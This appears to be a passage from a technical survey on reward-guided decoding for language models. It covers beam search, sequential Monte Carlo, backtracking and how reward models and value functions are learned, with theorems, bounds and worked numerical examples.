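Many decoders use the value function to search for a single best text instead of sampling. Beam search, which the value-guided search described earlier uses, keeps the W partial texts with the highest values at each step. Greedy decoding is the case W = 1. The last section showed that greedy decoding can get less reward than sampling even with an exact value function. In another example from Rohatgi's group, the gap is far larger and remains even when beam search keeps hundreds of partial texts.

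In the example, each text is 20 random bits. If the first bit is 1, the reward is always 1/512. If the first bit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The value function here averages the reward itself. It is 1/512 after a first bit of 1 and 1/1,024 after a first bit of 0, and neither value changes during the first half of the text. Every prefix that starts with 1 therefore outranks every prefix that starts with 0. By the tenth bit, 512 prefixes start with 1, enough to fill any beam of width up to 512, so the search keeps only prefixes that start with 1 and ends with a reward of 1/512.

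A decoder that samples in proportion to base probability times reward starts with 0 a third of the time. In those cases, it writes only 0s in the second half, because any 1 there would reduce the value to zero, and it earns a reward of 1. Its average reward is 0.33, about 170 times that of beam search. Someone who wants only the highest reward could draw ten such samples and keep the best, which earns the full reward 98% of the time.

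Beam search fails because the value of a prefix is calculated as if the base model will finish the text, and the base model would rarely write ten 0s in a row. Greedy decoding would find the reward of 1 if it used the best-case value from the last section, but sampled completions don't directly give that value. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that beam search gets a higher reward than sampling in other cases.

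The example also needs rewards of different sizes. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and the decoder compares all next tokens. The best token has at least the value of the current prefix, because a maximum is never below an average. Greedy decoding with an exact value function therefore never reaches a dead end and finishes with a right answer if one exists. So the example is not a reason to avoid search on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Errors in $\hat V$ are the danger there, because taking the maximum favors overrated prefixes, just as best-of-n favors overrated responses.

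### Reward models trained only on complete texts

Some decoders skip the training of a value function and apply an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, proposed a widely cited method of this kind. At each step, it takes the base model's k most likely next tokens and gives each the score

$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid y_{<t})+w\cdot\hat r(y_{<t}z),$$

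where w sets the strength of the guidance. The decoder then takes the token with the highest score or samples according to the scores. The reward model $\hat r$ comes from comparisons between complete responses.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that training a reward model on comparisons of complete responses does not constrain its scores for partial texts, because the loss depends only on the scores of complete responses. For example, a reward model could score every unfinished text 0 and every finished one perfectly. ARGS would then follow the base model until the last token, when there is almost nothing left to decide. Even unlimited comparisons of complete responses would not fix this, so it is a different problem from inaccuracy.

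The theorem shows only that the scores could be arbitrary. A real network may apply some of what it learned from complete texts to prefixes, but measurements suggest that it applies little. Nikulkov trained seven ordinary reward models, which picked the better of two complete responses 84% to 94% of the time. When they saw only the first half of each response, they were right 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores for partial responses agreed with the preferred full response 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50.

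Some of this drop is unavoidable, since five tokens may not reveal which response will turn out better, so the fair comparison is with a model trained to rate prefixes. Nikulkov's added penalties raised accuracy at the halfway point from 60% to 89% for the largest model (32 billion parameters) and from 52% to 58% for a model with 1.7 billion. So, at least for the large model, the first half of the response contained plenty of information that the model had not learned to use through ordinary training.

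Rashid and colleagues also compared a reward model's judgments of summaries with human judgments. Agreement was 43% to 50% on unfinished summaries and 80% on complete ones, but there were only about ten pairs at each length, so this adds little to the larger measurements.

ARGS nevertheless improved on ordinary decoding. Khanov and colleagues report a 20% higher average reward than greedy decoding, measured by the same reward model that guided the text. The reward rose with w up to a point and then fell. They suspect this is because strong guidance favors short-term reward. In Rashid's summarization test, average reward was −0.11 for ordinary sampling, 1.57 for ARGS and 2.06 for a greedy decoder with a reward model trained on prefixes. In the dialogue test, ARGS and the prefix-trained decoder both scored −0.97. Reward models trained on complete texts can evidently provide some guidance, though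 no theorem guarantees that they will.

The prefix-trained model in those tests is trained on the assumption that if one response beats another, each of its prefixes beats the other's prefix of the same length. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores then indicates how likely the first is to come from the winning response. The scores are therefore no longer arbitrary, but they are still inconsistent across lengths. Rashid and colleagues show that the scores define a separate tilted distribution for each prefix length, and that the decoder's next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two of these distributions. Generally, no single distribution over whole texts matches all of them. Rashid and colleagues accept this inconsistency to keep decoding fast, since the exact next-token probabilities of a single target are usually intractable.

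Xie and colleagues propose a stronger requirement, which they call score consistency. If one full response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes must score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They prove that greedy decoding then finds the highest-scoring response, but the requirement usually forces ties, which the proof overlooks. In the last section's example, token A always leads to a reward of 0.5, and token B leads to either 1 or 0. Since 1 is higher than 0.5, B must score at least as high as A, and since 0.5 is higher than 0, A must score at least as high as B. The two scores must therefore be equal, so they give no guidance on the most important choice.

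## Guarantees for resampling, search and backtracking

Token-by-token guidance never revisits a token, so a bad choice caused by an error in the value function stays in the text. Other decoders use extra computation to correct such errors. Some keep several partial texts and drop the weaker ones, and others erase tokens and try again. Given enough computation, several of these methods provably bring the output as close to the target as one likes, even with an inexact value function.

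A small example helps compare them. The base model writes A or B with equal probability, then 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a text passes a check if it ends in 1. The target is the base model restricted to texts that pass, so it returns A1 and B1 with equal probability. The exact value V, here the probability of passing, is 0.5 after either letter. The learned function $\hat V$ gives 0.9 after A and 0.3 after B, but is exact for finished texts. Token-by-token guidance with $\hat V$ returns A1 75% of the time.

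### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps N partial texts, called particles, and repeats three operations:

1. Extend each particle by one token, or one block of tokens, drawn from the base model.
2. Weight each particle by $\hat V(y_{\le t})/\hat V(y_{<t})$, the factor by which the new token changed its value.
3. Resample: draw N particles with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Good particles get copied and poor ones disappear.

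At the end, the decoder returns one particle, again drawn in proportion to the weights.

With 400 particles in the example, about 200 start with A and 200 with B. $\hat V$ is three times as high for A, so resampling leaves about 300 and 100. Half of each group then ends in 1. Each A1 has weight 1/0.9, or 1.11, and each B1 has weight 1/0.3, or 3.33. Both groups therefore have a total weight of about 167 (150 × 1.11 and 50 × 3.33), and the final draw is equally likely to return A1 or B1, because dividing by the old value has undone the preference for A. In general, when the weights along a text are multiplied, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final value divided by the starting value.

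This correction is exact only as the number of particles N goes to infinity. With N = 1, resampling does nothing and the output is an ordinary sample from the base model. A decoder that selects only at the end is soft best-of-n with n = N.

Resampling also makes the particles more alike, so some implementations do it only when the weights are uneven. Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo*, measure this unevenness by the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. Four particles with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9. Their method uses a small model's drafts to imitate a larger model quickly, and their theorem bounds the error of one round of resampling, not of a whole text.

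### Bellman error

Zhu and Lu ask how small the Bellman error of $\hat V$ must be for guidance to avoid an exponential search. The error is at most ε if, for every prefix, $\hat V$ is within a factor of 1 + ε of its average value after the base model adds one more token. A function that is consistent in the sense of the last section has a Bellman error of zero. They also assume that one step never changes $\hat V$ by more than a factor of L. This excludes values of zero, so their analysis does not cover strict pass/fail checks such as the one in the A/B example.

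Their lower bounds apply to any decoder that can sample next tokens and look up $\hat V$ for any prefix, but can return only texts it has sampled. Suppose the total variation distance between such a decoder's output distribution and the target is at most 1/3 on every problem that satisfies the assumptions. If the only assumption is the factor L, the decoder needs on the order of $L^{2H/3}$ operations for H steps. If the Bellman error is also at most ε, it needs on the order of $(1+\varepsilon)^{2H/3}$. In the proof, the texts that hold more than half of the target's probability depend on a hidden sequence of 2H/3 choices, which the decoder can find only by trying paths.

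For H = 1,000, the second expression is about 4 × 10²⁷ at ε = 0.1, 760 at ε = 0.01 and 2 at ε = 0.001. So the exponential obstacle disappears once ε is of order 1/H. Zhu and Lu also prove a positive result: sequential Monte Carlo gets within δ of the target if

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{L^6H(1+\varepsilon)^{6(H-1)}}{2\delta}.$$

At ε = 1/H, the exponential factor stays below e⁶, about 403, and the total running time grows like H². The constants are still large, and with L = 2, δ = 0.05 and H = 1,000, the bound requires 256 million particles. At ε = 0.01, it requires 5 × 10³¹ particles, while the lower bound is 760 operations, so the theory provides very little information about errors of that size.

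Guidance can be efficient even when the Bellman error exceeds 1/H. The condition is strict because errors of ε at each step can compound, putting $\hat V$ off by a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)^H$ in the worst case, but they can also offset one another. In the last section's example with a slight preference for the token a, the Bellman error is about 5% at nearly every step, which is fifty times 1/H for a text of 1,000 tokens. Yet $\hat V$ is never off by more than 10%, and methods described below handle this example in polynomial time. The 1/H requirement is necessary only when nothing else is known about the accuracy of $\hat V$.

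### Why one guided text is not enough

Token-by-token guidance is sequential Monte Carlo with one particle whose next token is drawn in proportion to base probability times $\hat V$. Zhu and Lu prove that its total variation distance from the target is at most 2Hε, so guaranteeing a distance of 0.05 at 1,000 tokens requires a Bellman error of at most one in 40,000. They add that the method can't reach arbitrary accuracy unless the reward model is perfect. An upper bound alone doesn't prove this, but the A/B example shows the problem. The decoder makes a single pass and can't use more computation to improve its accuracy, so it returns A1 75% of the time no matter how often one runs it.

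Zhu and Lu's remedy is a Metropolis–Hastings correction, a standard way to turn samples from the wrong distribution into samples from the right one. The decoder writes many complete guided texts and keeps one of them as the current text. Each text has the weight

$$w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\text{average of }\hat V\text{ after one more token from }y_{<t}}{\hat V(y_{<t})}.$$

A new text replaces the current one with probability $\min\{1,\,w_{\text{new}}/w_{\text{current}}\}$. In the A/B example, the weights of A1 and B1 are proportional to 0.5/0.9 and 0.5/0.3. The decoder always accepts a change from A1 to B1 and accepts the reverse a third of the time. Since guidance proposes A1 three times as often, each text is the current one half the time in the long run.

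A text's weight is the product of the Bellman errors along it. When ε is of order 1/H, all weights are within a constant factor of one another, and the number of guided texts needed grows only like log(1/δ), outside a rare failure event. The total computation is about H³, because each average in the formula must be estimated from roughly H² candidate tokens. For larger errors, the weights become more uneven as texts get longer. In the example that favors the token a by 10%, matching one exact sample takes about ten guided texts at a length of 1,000 tokens, but about 7 billion at 10,000 tokens.

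### Errors that are small only on average

A neural network can easily be wrong about a few odd prefixes, which violates any condition that must hold for every prefix. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound for sequential Monte Carlo that tolerates this. Let $\pi_t$ be the target's distribution over prefixes of length t, which is proportional to base probability times V, and let $\hat\pi_t$ be the same with $\hat V$. Their Theorem 3.2 makes two assumptions:

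- The token-level coefficient is at most C, so that no next token is more than C times as likely under the target as under the base model.
- The χ² divergence of $\pi_t$ from $\hat\pi_t$ is bounded at every length.

The decoder must also score finished texts exactly. Then the total variation distance between its output and the target is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\left(H+\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi_t\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)}\right).$$

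If the divergences are at most D, about $C(1+D)H^2/\delta^2$ particles are enough for a distance of δ. The divergence has a simple form:

$$1+\chi^2(\pi_t\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\!\left[\frac{\hat V}{V}\right]\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\!\left[\frac{V}{\hat V}\right].$$

For the first letter in the A/B example, these averages are 1.2 and 1.11, so the divergence is 0.33. Multiplying all values at one length by a constant doesn't change the divergence, as it should be, because resampling depends only on relative values. Both averages are over the target's prefixes, so large errors on prefixes that the target rarely produces often have little effect.

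The proof tracks the decoder's running estimate of the normalizing constant Z, which for a pass/fail check is the base model's probability of passing. Each round of extending and resampling leaves the estimate correct on average but adds noise. The decoder's distance from the target is at most half the average relative error of the final estimate. Many earlier analyses instead controlled the variance of such estimates, which a rare event can make enormous. Golowich and colleagues construct a 60-step case in which about one text in a billion enters a branch where $\hat V$ doubles at each step for 30 steps, then halves at each step until it is correct again. The variance is then about a billion divided by N, so a proof based on variance would require about a billion particles. The χ² divergences never exceed 2, and under the new theorem about a million particles are enough for δ = 0.1.

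Even this theorem requires far more particles than some problems need. Suppose the base model writes 1,000 random bits, the target writes 1 with probability 2/3 at each position, and the value function is exact. Golowich and colleagues show that sequential Monte Carlo with N particles then writes 1 with a probability that is too low by about 0.15/N. About 80 particles are enough to get within a distance of 0.05 of the target. Theorem 3.2 requires 533 million for the same accuracy, and Zhu and Lu's bound requires 114,000.

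The shortfall of 1s arises because particles compete. When many particles happen to draw a 1 in the same step, the total weight rises and each gets a smaller share. For this reason the number of particles must grow like √H, although a single guided text would be exact here. Golowich and colleagues remove the competition with rejection sampling. The decoder picks a random particle, extends it, and accepts the result with probability proportional to the change in value, until it has N acceptances. The bound becomes

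$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi_t\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)},$$

which is zero for an exact value function even with one particle. In the example with the token a, at 1,000 tokens, it reduces the guaranteed requirement from about 600 million particles to 900,000.

Two further results cover better and worse value functions. If $\hat V$ is within a constant factor of V for every prefix, a decoder that sometimes discards the whole run and starts over needs on the order of H·log(H/δ) particles, so high accuracy requires few additional particles. If the errors are so heavy-tailed that the χ² divergence is infinite, the second result gives a bound with an extra term for the probability of very large errors, which more particles do not remove.

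Methods that choose their particles without looking ahead need more particles as the length H grows, at least in the worst case. Golowich and colleagues prove that no such method can succeed in every case with only log H/(4 log log H) particles, even if $\hat V$ is always within a factor of about 20 of the true value. This expression is just 1.3 at H = 1,000,000, so the result matters for theory but hardly restricts a decoder with 32 particles.

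### Backtracking with VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, which keeps one partial text and moves randomly through the tree of all partial texts. The root is the empty text, the children of a text add one token, and the leaves are the finished texts. From a text y, VGB gives the possible moves these weights:

- remove the last token: $\hat V(y)$
- add token z: $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid y)\,\hat V(yz)$

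At each step, VGB leaves the text unchanged with probability 1/2. Otherwise it adds or removes a token, choosing among the possible moves in proportion to their weights. The steps that leave the text unchanged prevent the walk from alternating forever between even and odd lengths. Without the option to remove a token, VGB would be token-by-token guidance. It generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 to turn approximate counting into approximate sampling.

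In the A/B example, the weights at the empty text are 0.45 for A and 0.15 for B, so VGB moves to A with probability 37.5%, moves to B with probability 12.5%, and otherwise stays. At A, going back has weight 0.9, adding 1 has weight 0.5, and adding 0 has weight 0 because A0 fails. When VGB moves from A, it therefore erases the A 64% of the time. At B, going back has a weight of only 0.3, so when VGB moves, it goes forward to B1 62.5% of the time. From a finished text, the only possible move is back. The table shows where the walk is after different numbers of steps.

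| Steps | Empty | A | B | A1 | B1 | Share of A1 among finished texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 0 | |
| 2 | 39.4% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 63% |
| 10 | 28.0% | 33.8% | 16.2% | 12.3% | 9.7% | 56% |
| Unlimited | 27.3% | 31.8% | 18.2% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 50% |

The walk moves to the overrated letter more often, but it is also more likely to turn back from there. These effects cancel exactly, for any tree and any positive errors at the unfinished texts. At every text, VGB chooses among the adjacent edges in proportion to their weights, where the edge between a text y and its parent has weight $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\hat V(y)$. In such a walk, the long-run share of time spent at each text is proportional to the total weight of its edges, because the flow along every edge is then equal in both directions. A finished text has only one edge, so its share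 is proportional to its base probability times its final value, which is the target. Errors at unfinished texts affect how long the walk takes and how often it is at a finished text, but not the proportions among finished texts.

The running time is easiest to understand when the value function is exact. The weight for going back then equals the total weight of all continuations, so the length of the text changes like a fair random walk, which needs about H² moves to reach length H. For 1,000 tokens that is about a million moves, compared with 1,000 for token-by-token guidance. Dividing the text into 16 blocks would reduce this to about 256 moves, but sampling each move is then harder and requires rough knowledge of both the token-level coefficient and the size of the errors.

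Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if $\hat V$ is always within a factor κ of V and finished texts have exact scores, VGB gets within δ of the target after order $H^2\kappa^4\log(1/\delta)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. This bound applies only to runs that end in a finished text, and a run does so with probability at least 1/(8κH). Repeating the run until it ends in a finished text brings the total number of steps to about H³, and making the walk pause longer at finished texts reduces this to H². VGB must make its moves one after another, whereas sequential Monte Carlo can extend all its particles in parallel.

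In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop at the first finished text to save time, and they note that this can bias the output. In the A/B example, A1 is the first finished text 63% of the time, about halfway between its rate under token-by-token guidance and its target rate.

### Average errors and backtracking

VGB also has a guarantee for errors that are small only on average. It assumes that, at every length, the averages of $\hat V/V$ and $V/\hat V$ over the target's prefixes are at most κ. VGB runs for on the order of $H^5\kappa^6/\delta^4$ steps and returns the text from a random step. For all but a fraction δ of the target's output, a text's probability under VGB is at least $\delta/(48H\kappa^2)$ times its probability under the target. With H = 1,000, κ = 1.1 and δ = 0.1, the guarantee allows a text to be about 580,000 times less likely under VGB than under the target, even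 after more than 10¹⁹ steps. The power of H was not optimized.

This guarantees coverage rather than accuracy. It is still useful if a checker can recognize good answers, because best-of-n on VGB's outputs can then nearly match the target's success rate. The number of outputs needed is about $48H\kappa^2/\delta$ times a logarithm (the paper's proposition mistakenly prints the inverse of the main factor).

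Golowich and colleagues use the same bounds on the averages to prove a much stronger guarantee, closeness to the target in total variation, with about H² particles. Their theorem requires exact scores for finished texts and a bounded token-level coefficient, neither of which VGB's average-case theorem needs. They also prove that the partial texts VGB visits between returns to the start have the same distribution as the particles in a variant of sequential Monte Carlo, so the two methods are closely related.

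Both theorems average errors over the target's prefixes, but developers usually train value functions on the base model's samples. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a small average error on those samples isn't enough. In one of their examples, here with 40 bits, the first 20 bits must all be 0, and more than half of the target's output is a single text whose last 20 bits form a secret code. The learned function $\hat V$ is exact for the first 20 bits but doesn't depend on the code in the last 20. Almost no base model sample begins with 20 zeros, so the average ratios between V and $\hat V$ on those samples are within one in a million of 1. But a decoder that relies on $\hat V$ alone has no information about the code, so for some code it returns that text at most once in a million tries.

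### Block search with a learned value

The value-guided search of Wang and colleagues resembles sequential Monte Carlo, but it ranks partial texts instead of weighting them. With a budget of N and a width of w, the decoder samples N blocks of text and keeps the N/w with the highest values. It then samples w continuations of each block it kept, keeps the best N/w, and repeats this until every solution is finished. When w = N, it keeps only one partial solution each round, which makes it the same as blockwise best-of-n. A width of 2 worked best. For large budgets, the group splits the samples among several independent searches to keep the solutions varied.

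The decoder groups the finished solutions by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns a solution from the group with the highest total. It would therefore choose an answer reached by three solutions that score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 over an answer reached by only one solution that scores 0.9.

The paper's only formal result is that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training would make the value model predict the exact probability that a particular 1.5-billion-parameter model finishes a partial solution correctly. The paper also uses this value model to guide generators with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which have different chances of finishing correctly. It does not bound the search's regret or the effect of errors in the value model, and it shows the advantages of the width, the block length and the vote only by experiment.

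Simple arguments give two modest guarantees. First, the expected number of times a search over K blocks samples a given solution is at most $N w^{K-1}$ times the solution's base probability, so the search can't raise that probability by more than this factor, whatever the value model. For N = 64 and K = 4, the limit is 512 with w = 2 and almost 17 million with w = 64. Second, if the search keeps only one partial solution each round and the values are exact for the generator, it succeeds at least as often as a single ordinary sample, because the best of several blocks has at least the average value. A single sample is a weak baseline, since the same budget would allow a majority vote over N complete solutions.

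More computation does not correct the value model's errors in block search. Suppose no text starting with A passes, though $\hat V$ is still 0.9 after A. Sequential Monte Carlo with 400 particles keeps about 100 that start with B, and after the last token only texts that read B1 have any weight. But block search with N = 400 and w = 4 keeps the best quarter of its candidates, which almost certainly all start with A, so it fails. A larger budget makes this failure even more certain. Exact values don't always prevent failure either, as the last section's example with rewards of different sizes showed.

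### The methods compared

| Method | Target | What the value function must satisfy | Cost for H steps | Can more computation remove the remaining error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token guidance | Tilted distribution | Bellman error well below 1/H | One pass | No |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, Zhu and Lu | Tilted distribution | Bellman error of order 1/H and bounded changes, for every prefix | About H particles | Yes, at least as fast as 1/N |
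| Sequential Monte Carlo, Golowich and colleagues | Tilted distribution | Ratios to V bounded on average over the target's prefixes | About H² particles | Yes, at least as fast as 1/√N |
| Guided texts with Metropolis–Hastings | Tilted distribution | Same as for Zhu and Lu's bound | About H³ | Yes, exponentially fast, outside a rare event |
| VGB, uniform errors | Tilted distribution | Within a constant factor of V for every prefix | H² to H³ steps | Yes, exponentially fast |
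| VGB, average errors | Coverage of the tilted distribution | Ratios to V bounded on average over the target's prefixes | About H⁵ steps | Not guaranteed |
| Value-guided block search | An answer with a high total score | No theorem | About N complete solutions | No |

Each "yes" assumes that the decoder scores finished texts with the true reward. If a reward model scores them, the same methods converge to the distribution tilted by that reward model, which in the first section's example produces almost only bad responses. As with the previous section's consistent value functions, if the final values are wrong by up to a factor of κ, a text's probability can be wrong by up to a factor of κ², and more steps do not reduce this error. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the reward changes exp(reward/β) by a factor of 2.7, so the probability can be wrong by up to a factor of 7.4.

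## Where an accurate reward model or value function would come from

The decoding guarantees take some error as given, such as ε for a reward model or κ for a value function. The size of that error depends on training, which has its own theorems and assumptions. Huang and colleagues explicitly leave reward model training out of their theory.

### Realizability and three sources of error

Training selects one function from a class, such as everything a particular neural network can compute with different weights. Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the truth, meaning the true reward or the exact value function. Rohatgi and colleagues list three reasons why a learned value function is inexact, and all three apply to reward models too:

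- Misspecification: the class doesn't contain the truth. Suppose every function in the class depends only on a response's length, and long answers are right 60% of the time and short ones 40%. Even with unlimited data, the best fit just scores long answers higher, and best-of-n never gets above 60% accuracy.
- Finite data: the class contains the truth, but the data can't yet distinguish it from other functions.
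- Optimization: the data identify a good function, but the training procedure doesn't find it.

More data reduces only the second error. Most theorems assume that the first and third are zero.

### Learning rewards from comparisons

The standard link between rewards and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each response has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strengths are exponentials of rewards, then

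$$P(y\text{ beats }y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^*(y)-r^*(y'))}}.$$

A response whose reward is 1 higher than another's wins 73% of comparisons between them, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins 88%. Training fits the reward function to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt has no observable effect on comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) fixes the offset by requiring the reward function's parameters to sum to zero. Best-of-n and the tilted distribution don't depend on the offset, but a decoder that stops at the first score above a fixed threshold does. Training on comparisons within each prompt allows the offset to vary between prompts.

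The offset is also harmless for the squared-error theory. If y and y′ are independent draws from the base model, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')-r^*(y)+r^*(y')\big)^2\Big]=2\,\min_c\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(y)-r^*(y)-c\big)^2\Big].$$

So half the average squared error in reward differences is the familiar ε², measured at the best offset.

Suppose the class of reward functions has F members, including the true reward, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With m comparisons of base-model responses, the standard likelihood argument shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error in reward differences is at most 41·log(F/δ)/m. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) has a lemma of the same form for the training pairs, but its printed constant, 2e, is too small even for a class of two functions. With 1,000 candidate functions and δ = 0.05,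 reaching ε = 0.1 takes about 20,000 comparisons, and ε = 0.01 takes about 2 million.

A neural network with a million 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2 to the power of 16 million functions, so the bound requires over 2 trillion comparisons for ε = 0.01. That is too many to collect in practice. The theorem is useful for showing how the error scales with m, but not for estimating how much data a neural network needs.

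### Why large reward gaps are expensive

The constant of 41 holds only for rewards within a range of 1. For a range of 10, the same argument gives about 176,000, because the win probability flattens out as the reward gap grows. A response whose reward is 10 higher than its opponent's loses once in 22,000 comparisons, and one whose reward is 11 higher loses once in 60,000. Telling the two responses apart from such comparisons requires seeing several losses, so the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the gap.

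Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that large gaps are common in practice, for example when a question has a unique correct answer. They propose choosing better opponents. The two responses above differ by only 1, so if people compare them directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and 100 comparisons are usually enough. Chen's algorithm trains in rounds and takes each round's opponent from the previous round's policy, so the opponent improves as the policy does. For a reward range of R, the number of comparisons grows like R⁷ instead of exponentially, assuming realizability and win probabilities that are linear in known features. But R⁷ doesn't drop below e^R until R is about 21.5, a gap at which the worse response would win once in two billion comparisons. The theorem therefore improves the growth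 rate but won't save much data at ordinary gaps.

An ablation in the same paper supports the intuition. One policy was trained on comparisons between its own responses, and another on comparisons with the base model. After two rounds, both beat the base model 87% of the time because it was a weak opponent, but the first policy had a higher average reward-model score (−3.35 versus −4.09).

This matters for best-of-n because best-of-100 chooses mostly among the top 1% of responses. If the training pairs are independent draws from the base model, only one pair in 10,000 contains two responses from that group.

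### Is there a true reward to learn?

Sriraman and Block's doubt about numerical true rewards doesn't apply to a proof checker or a test suite. But human preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, which implies that if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A beats C 88% of the time.

A group's preferences can be impossible to represent with a reward function even if each person is consistent. Suppose a third of the raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. No reward function reproduces this cycle. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Realizability then fails for every class of reward functions, so a larger network can't help.

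Even when the model fits, its rewards may not measure what a developer cares about. The size of a reward gap depends only on how often raters disagree. If a response with a typo loses to its corrected version 99% of the time, the gap is 4.6. If most raters overlook a wrong drug dose, a response containing it might lose to its corrected version 55% of the time, a gap of 0.2. A decoder that maximizes this reward will accept the wrong dose to avoid the typo. Switching to win rates doesn't fix this, because most of the same raters would also prefer the response with the wrong dose to the one with the typo.

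*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a further mismatch between training and use. Developers fit the reward function to comparisons but then use it to optimize a policy, and a function that fits the comparisons well can still lead to a suboptimal policy.

### Learning a value function from completions

Value functions are easier in one respect, because a computer can produce the training data by sampling and scoring completions. With the score written as T = exp(reward/β), training minimizes the average of (V̂ − T)². For any one partial text and any prediction v,

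$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-T)^2\big]=\big(v-\mathbb{E}[T]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(T).$$

The variance doesn't depend on v, so the best prediction is the mean of T, which is the value V. If the class contains V (realizability), regression therefore converges to V as the data grow. Most partial texts appear only once in the data, so the network has to estimate their values from similar texts, and realizability justifies this.

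Zhou and colleagues stress that the target here is fixed. Many reinforcement learning methods instead train each prediction toward the network's own later predictions. Those targets change as the network learns, which can make training unstable, and the convergence proofs for these methods need stronger assumptions than realizability.

The difficulty is the variance. Suppose one completion in 1,000 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0:

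| β | Share of the mean that comes from the rare completion | Completions needed for a typical error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 1,650 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 91,000 |
| 0.05 | 99.9998% | 100,000 |

At β = 0.1 the true mean is 23. A batch of 100 completions misses the rare one 90% of the time, and the estimate is then 1. If the rare completion appears once, the estimate is 221, so no batch of 100 gives an estimate near 23.

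The last column levels off because the reward is pass/fail. Zhou's group prove that if the base model succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation of exp(reward/β) is at most √((1−p)/p) times its mean, whatever β is. If the reward can take any value between 0 and 1, no such bound holds for every β. In the worst case, the squared ratio of standard deviation to mean is sinh²(1/(2β)), which also appears in the bound for soft best-of-n. At β = 0.05 this squared ratio is 121 million, and reducing the error to 10% could require 12 billion completions.

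Squared error makes training harder still, because with β = 0.1 and a correct prediction of 23, each success adds about a million times as much to the loss as each failure. Zhou's group avoids these huge targets by predicting the distribution of rewards, which for pass/fail tasks means learning p with a likelihood-based loss. In their ablation, this loss beat squared error by 0.9 percentage points on one mathematics benchmark and 2.0 on another. But if the data contain no successes for a problem, the network can still only estimate p from other problems.

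Their training also departs from the theory by discarding problems on which all 16 sampled solutions were right or all were wrong. A problem with a success rate of 0.001 passes this filter only 1.6% of the time, and when it does, an average of 6.3% of its solutions are right, so the filter makes such a problem look about 60 times easier than it is. This may do little harm to decoding, since multiplying every value on a prompt by the same factor leaves the decoder unchanged.

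### The guarantee of Q♯

Training only on the base model's texts can leave a value function wrong on the guided decoder's, so Q♯, the algorithm of Zhou's group, collects data from its own decoder. The version in the theorem repeats the following for K rounds, at every position t of the text:

1. Write the first t − 1 tokens with the current guided decoder.
2. Add one token chosen uniformly from the whole vocabulary.
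3. Let the base model finish the text, and record the reward.

After each round, a learning procedure updates the estimated reward distributions. The data depend on earlier estimates, so theorems about independent samples don't apply. Zhou and colleagues instead assume an online learner whose total loss exceeds that of the true function by at most a fixed amount, however the data arise. If the class has F functions and contains the true one, a known algorithm keeps this excess down to about log F. That algorithm must keep a weight on every function, which is impossible for a neural network, so the practical version retrains the network instead.

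Let v be the vocabulary size, and let b be log(1/δ) plus the learner's excess loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_\beta(\pi_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi^k)\big]\;\lesssim\;v\,R_{\max}\left(\sqrt{b\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathrm{CV}_{t,k}^2}\;+\;b\,E\right).$$

π^k is the decoder in round k. CV is the standard deviation of exp(reward/β) divided by its mean, averaged over the partial texts from steps 1 and 2. E is the largest value of exp(R_max/β)/V over the base model's partial texts, so it is at most exp(R_max/β). The only assumption about the function class is realizability.

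The proof first bounds each decoder's regret by the errors in its soft values. The error at whichever token the decoder prefers is at most v times the average error over a random token, which is why v appears in the bound. Each soft value's error is at most roughly CV times the distance between the true and learned reward distributions, plus a smaller term. The learner's loss controls those distances.

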